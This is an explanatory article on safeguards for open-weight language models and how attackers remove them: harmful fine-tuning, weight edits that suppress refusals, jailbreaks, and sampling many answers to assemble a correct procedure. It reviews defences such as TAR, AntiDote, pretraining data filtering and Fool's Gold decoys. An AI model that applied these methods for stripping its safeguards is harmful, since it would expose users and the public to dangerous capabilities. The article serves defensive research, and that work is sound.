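More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They accepted that the models carry distinct risks, but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. A removable adapter doesn't resolve this disagreement about the total effect of open releases, because it can improve the products of willing developers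 while leaving attackers' capabilities unchanged.

### Assessing the risk without the adapter

Testing only the hardened model shows a developer how it will behave for people who keep the hardening. That is the right test for a hosted service, provided it covers the exact version in use. For an open-weight release, the developer should also test the underlying model without the adapter, to see what leaving it out would expose, and a version whose ordinary refusals no longer work, to get some idea of what a hostile user with the weights could obtain.

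Dombrowski and colleagues' results show that testing a model with its safeguards intact can be misleading. Their estimate of dangerous capabilities stayed below 0.05 for most of the original Llama-3 models and was roughly constant as the models grew. After the researchers removed the safeguards, the estimate rose with model size. A developer who saw only the first results could have concluded that a much larger model was no more dangerous to release.

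Few developers publish tests of altered models. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released between January and October 2025. Only OpenAI reported such tests, for gpt-oss, and no developer mentioned training intended to resist tampering. Some developers may have run tests without reporting them, and the survey does not cover later releases.

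OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss as an adversary might and reported that the altered versions did not reach OpenAI's "high" capability thresholds. If the fine-tuning was strong enough, this result is better evidence of what a hostile weight holder could do than a low attack success rate on the original model, because it doesn't depend on the safeguards staying in place. But an attacker with more resources or a new method could produce a more dangerous version. Casper and colleagues note that researchers still lack a standard set of alterations to test when estimating the worst case.

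The assessment also depends on what the developer adds to the files already available. Bengio and colleagues describe marginal risk as the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. If a chat model is already public, publishing a hardening adapter for it probably adds little risk of misuse, because anyone who drops the adapter only gets back the model they could already download.

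Releasing a new underlying model with its adapter is a different decision because it makes the unhardened model available for the first time. The developer should then assess the marginal risk of the model without the adapter, including versions with weakened refusals. Bengio and colleagues point out that comparing it with existing models has a limitation, because a series of releases can raise the total risk substantially even if each one adds only a little.

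## Whether hardening can be made difficult to remove

A safeguard is tamper-resistant if undoing it takes a lot of data, computation or skill. Since no safeguard withstands unlimited fine-tuning, anyone claiming tamper resistance has to say how much tampering the safeguard withstood. Researchers measure that amount in training steps, tokens, computation or effort, and Casper and colleagues point out that the results of such different tests are hard to compare.

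Measured resistance to tampering also depends on when researchers test the model. Suppose a model's safeguards fail after 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning and its general abilities collapse after 1,000. A test at the end of the run would find a useless model, but an attacker could stop at step 100. *TamperTest*, a testing framework presented in 2026, therefore tracks a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning and summarises it in one number, the tamper resistance integral.

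Ham and colleagues fine-tuned a hardened model and found that a model can resist jailbreaks without resisting tampering. The reverse also happens. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested models with safeguards against harmful fine-tuning. Simple, well-known attacks that involved no fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

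### Why an optional file is not enough

A weight holder who wants harmful answers will start from whichever version of the model is easiest to misuse. If C(v) is the cost of getting those answers from version v, the cost that matters is

C = min over all available versions v of C(v).

If a developer releases a hardened version that withstands 10,000 steps of fine-tuning alongside the original, which withstands only 50, an attacker needs just over 50 steps. An optional adapter can't raise that number, because the model is also available without it. A safeguard can be tamper-resistant only if every released version has it. A developer can still train the safeguard with LoRA, provided that they merge the update into the weights before release and never publish the original weights.

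If another developer has already publicly released an unprotected model of similar ability, protecting a new one does little to hinder misuse.

### Training against simulated tampering

Adversarial training can also prepare a model for tampering if it searches for harmful changes to the weights instead of harmful inputs. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called TAR that does this. During training, TAR repeatedly fine-tunes the model on harmful data, using an attack drawn from a prepared set. It measures on separate data how well the safeguard survived, then adjusts the original weights to make the safeguard more durable. It also trains on ordinary examples to protect the model's general abilities. The method takes a lot of compute because each round of training includes a small fine-tuning attack.

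*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) replaced the simulated fine-tuning with a hypernetwork, which is a network that generates weights for another network. Given the model's activations at a layer for a harmful prompt, the hypernetwork produces, in a single pass, a LoRA update meant to make the model comply. The defence is also a LoRA update, of rank 16, and its training alternates with the hypernetwork's.

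Let y_s be a safe response to x and y_h a harmful one. With the hostile update attached, the model's preference for the safe response is

m = log P(y_s | x) − log P(y_h | x).

In the adversary's turn, the defence stays frozen and the hypernetwork learns to minimise −log σ(−m), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. In the defender's turn, the hypernetwork stays frozen and the defence learns to minimise −log σ(m). If m is 2, the defender's loss is 0.13. A better hostile update that lowers m to −2 raises the loss to 2.13, and the defence must then change until the model prefers the safe response again.

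The software removes the hostile update before it works out the losses that protect ordinary abilities. The defender's total loss is

L = L_safe + 0.8 L_CE + 0.3 L_KL,

where L_CE rewards good answers to general instructions and mathematics problems, and L_KL keeps the model's predictions close to the original's.

Sanyal and colleagues defended ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each on data that was one-fifth harmful. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from four of the models after this fine-tuning. Booster is another defence against harmful fine-tuning.

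| Model | No special defence | TAR | Booster | AntiDote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1 | 28.5 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Aya Expanse-8B | 39.4 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.8 | 30.4 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.2 | 33.0 | 13.5 | 9.8 |

AntiDote did far better than TAR on every model, but its lead over Booster was sometimes negligible. Booster did better when the researchers fine-tuned on school mathematics mixed with harmful data, with 6.5% unsafe answers against AntiDote's 8.8%. The paper's main claim is that AntiDote is up to 27.4% more robust than earlier defences. The main text doesn't explain how this figure was calculated, though AntiDote's 9.8 is 27.4% lower than Booster's 13.5 on Gemma-3-27B.

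The paper also reports that AntiDote kept harmful answers low against most of the 52 attacks tested. Booster and TAR did slightly better against prompts that framed a request as hypothetical or hid it among harmless instructions. The 52 attacks include jailbreak prompts and manipulation of activations as well as changes to the weights, so the count is a poor measure of how much weight tampering the model can withstand. The fine-tuning test is more relevant, but the main paper gives only its data mix, not the number of training steps.

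Sanyal and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the weights and no fixed budget. The attacker they simulate is much more limited, since it can only add low-rank updates that the hypernetwork has learned to generate. All ten models were also already public without the defence, so a real attacker would have no reason to fine-tune the AntiDote version. The experiment is best read as a trial for developers who would apply the method before a model's first release.

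### What later tests found

TAR has had more outside scrutiny. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues used several case studies to caution against over-reliance on such methods in their current state. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues chose not to use TAR as a baseline, partly because of the compute it requires. They cite two earlier evaluations in which TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models write less fluently and lose unrelated abilities.

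Casper and colleagues describe a wider gap between developers' claims and outside tests. Papers that propose a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last only several hundred training steps. Defences that survive longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency. AntiDote's results come from its own developers, so they warrant similar caution until someone else has attacked it.

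One explanation is that each method trains against a narrow class of attacks. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a more varied set. Researchers are still pursuing the approach, for example in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

### Removing hazardous material before training

Training against tampering leaves dangerous knowledge in the model and is meant to keep people from reaching it. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep models from learning it in the first place. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with and without a filter that removed text related to biological threats.

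The filter works in two stages. The first keeps any document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist, which covers about 92% of the pre-training collection. The second uses a small classifier to select which of the remaining documents to keep. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In the strongest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist caught, including a good deal of harmless science.

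The researchers tested the filtered models with biology questions that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a second test that scored some answers separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test.

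O'Brien and colleagues tested tamper resistance by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text on the filtered subject, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, and the team reported a more than tenfold improvement over existing post-training safeguards. Those safeguards included circuit breakers, trained as LoRA adapters on six layers. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly made the circuit breakers ineffective but did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

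Even this much fine-tuning costs little. It took about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates the cost at roughly $200, and Casper and colleagues mention tens of dollars for attacks of several thousand steps. The attacker also needs a large collection of relevant text and has to know what to collect. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

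Filtering also fails if someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract with each question. Adding circuit breakers made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. A person who already has the right paper gains less from the model, though it could still help them understand and apply the paper.

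According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work for whole scientific fields, but not for simple tendencies such as writing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. They also cite a study of OpenAI's gpt-oss in which one form of filtering was ineffective. Filtering is particularly awkward for computer security, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Of the three approaches, filtering fits best with a removable jailbreak adapter, because the model has less knowledge of dangerous subjects even after someone removes the adapter. But the developer has to filter the data before training, so filtering can't protect an existing model. It would also fail if people could get an unfiltered model of similar ability. O'Brien and colleagues published their own unfiltered model for research, although it was not competitive with the leading models of its size.

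### Making a tampered model unreliable

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, but found no compelling evidence that it improved on filtering alone. Russinovich (2026) had more success in *Fool's Gold*, where he assumes that an attacker will remove the model's refusals and trains the model to give wrong answers once that has happened.

The attack he has in mind is a direct edit to the weights that suppresses refusal and leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. Training applies a simulated version of this edit and teaches the edited model to produce decoys, which are detailed answers to dangerous requests with one critical element wrong, such as a quantity or the order of steps. The same weights must behave normally when nobody has edited them. The loss for the first stage is

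L = L_decoy + L_refuse + 2 L_KL,

where only L_decoy is calculated with the simulated edit in place. L_refuse preserves the released model's refusals, and L_KL keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original's. A second stage samples answers from the edited model and trains it to prefer the flawed ones over the usable ones. The changes are LoRA updates, which the developer merges into the weights before release.

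Russinovich checked the mechanism by replacing the decoys with a harmless marker phrase. When he trained Qwen3-14B to produce the phrase under the simulated edit, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of responses before a real attack and 99.98% after one. With ordinary training, it appeared in 78.31% of responses before an attack and 0.14% after. A model can therefore learn behaviour that appears almost only after someone removes its refusals.

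He then applied the full method to eight models and ran a new attack on each. Seven met the targets he had set in advance. Depending on the model, between 51% and 90% of those seven models' answers to new dangerous requests contained a fatal flaw, meaning the procedure would fail as written. The table compares four of these models with undefended copies attacked in the same way. The last column shows how often an attacker could assemble a fully correct procedure by combining 64 answers to the same request.

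| Model | Flawed answers, undefended | Flawed answers, defended | Correct procedure from 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6% | 89.9% | 8.3% |
| gemma-4-31B | 1.8% | 85.7% | 25.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2% | 72.6% | No valid measurement |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0% | 50.8% | 62.5% |

Repeated sampling largely defeated the defence on Qwen3.5-27B, where correct details recurred across answers but errors varied. On Qwen3-14B, the errors recurred too. The last column covers only 24 requests per model, so 8.3% is two requests.

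An automatic judge decided which answers were flawed. A specialist who reviewed a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts confirmed about 86% of the fatal flaws, but also found many flaws in answers the judge had passed, including answers from undefended models. Correcting for this cuts the estimated benefit roughly in half. A standard attack success rate would not show any of the benefit, because the attacked models comply with nearly every request.

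The defence depends on the attacker having no other source of correct information. Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance without checking accuracy left more than half of Qwen3-14B's answers flawed. Fine-tuning on harmless data lowered the share of flawed answers from 83% to 42%, but mostly by making the answers vaguer, and the share of correct details did not rise. Fine-tuning on another model's answers to 100 dangerous requests cut the share of flawed answers to 29.5% and more than doubled the share of correct details.

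Russinovich states that the scheme also fails if a public copy of the original model exists, so he proposes it only for first releases and used public models as stand-ins for unreleased ones. The scheme does not protect against jailbreaks either, because the decoys are meant to stay dormant until someone edits the weights. When a jailbreak worked on the protected Qwen3-14B with its weights unedited, the model's answers were about as accurate as the original's.

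### Costs to legitimate modification

People download open weights partly to change them, so a safeguard that resisted every change would make the weights much less valuable. The three approaches burden honest users differently.

Developers can still teach a model defended with AntiDote ordinary tasks, with little measured loss of accuracy. After fine-tuning on four benchmarks, the defended model averaged 66.4% accuracy, compared with 66.2% without the defence, and the largest drop on any benchmark was 0.6 points. These results don't cover people with a good reason to weaken the model's refusals, such as security investigators. A defence that works against attackers would also hinder these users, because both groups are trying to make the same change.

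Filtering mainly harms researchers in the filtered field. O'Brien and colleagues found no general loss of ability outside biology and only minor effects on school and college biology. They left virology and medical genomics out of their biology score because those subjects overlap with the knowledge they wanted to remove. A vaccine researcher might need that knowledge, but the safeguard is built to resist the fine-tuning that would restore it. Putting the relevant papers in the prompt would often be easier.

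Fool's Gold has a more serious drawback because it can mislead people who have done nothing wrong. Someone may download an altered copy without knowing its history and receive confident, false instructions. Some of the errors could also be dangerous. In an audit of answers from attacked models, 6.9% of the defended models' outputs could have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed outputs from undefended models.

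False answers can also appear in unedited models and on harmless topics. Before any attack, the defended gpt-oss-20b gave specific wrong values for harmless laboratory procedures about five percentage points more often than the original. Ordinary fine-tuning might also trigger decoys, since it can weaken refusals by accident. Russinovich's fine-tuning tests all began with a model whose refusals were already gone, so they don't show whether this happens.

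Russinovich writes that any release would need a notice on the model's page and a way to trace altered copies. An honest user who reads the notice can avoid altered copies, but people who share those copies may omit the notice. He has not released any of the defended models, and he considers making decoys reliably safe an unsolved problem.

### How mature the techniques are

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) concluded that technical safeguards for open-weight models "remain immature". It reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse methods that try to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge. It described filtering the training data as more robust, but warned that developers can't easily find every harmful document in such large datasets.

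Work published in 2026 gives little reason to revise that judgement. Besides Kuo and colleagues' results, Russinovich cites a study by Zloczower and colleagues in which fine-tuning attacks adapted to the defence defeated tamper-resistant training as a class. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented the same year, argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete goal, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations much more easily.

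It is also unclear how these defences would fare on the largest models. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering at 6.9 billion parameters, AntiDote's largest model had 27 billion and Fool's Gold's had 122 billion, while some open-weight models now have more than two trillion. Each fine-tuning step takes more compute on a larger model, which helps the defender, but a larger model might also need fewer steps to recover what the developer tried to suppress. The forum post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps changes with model size.
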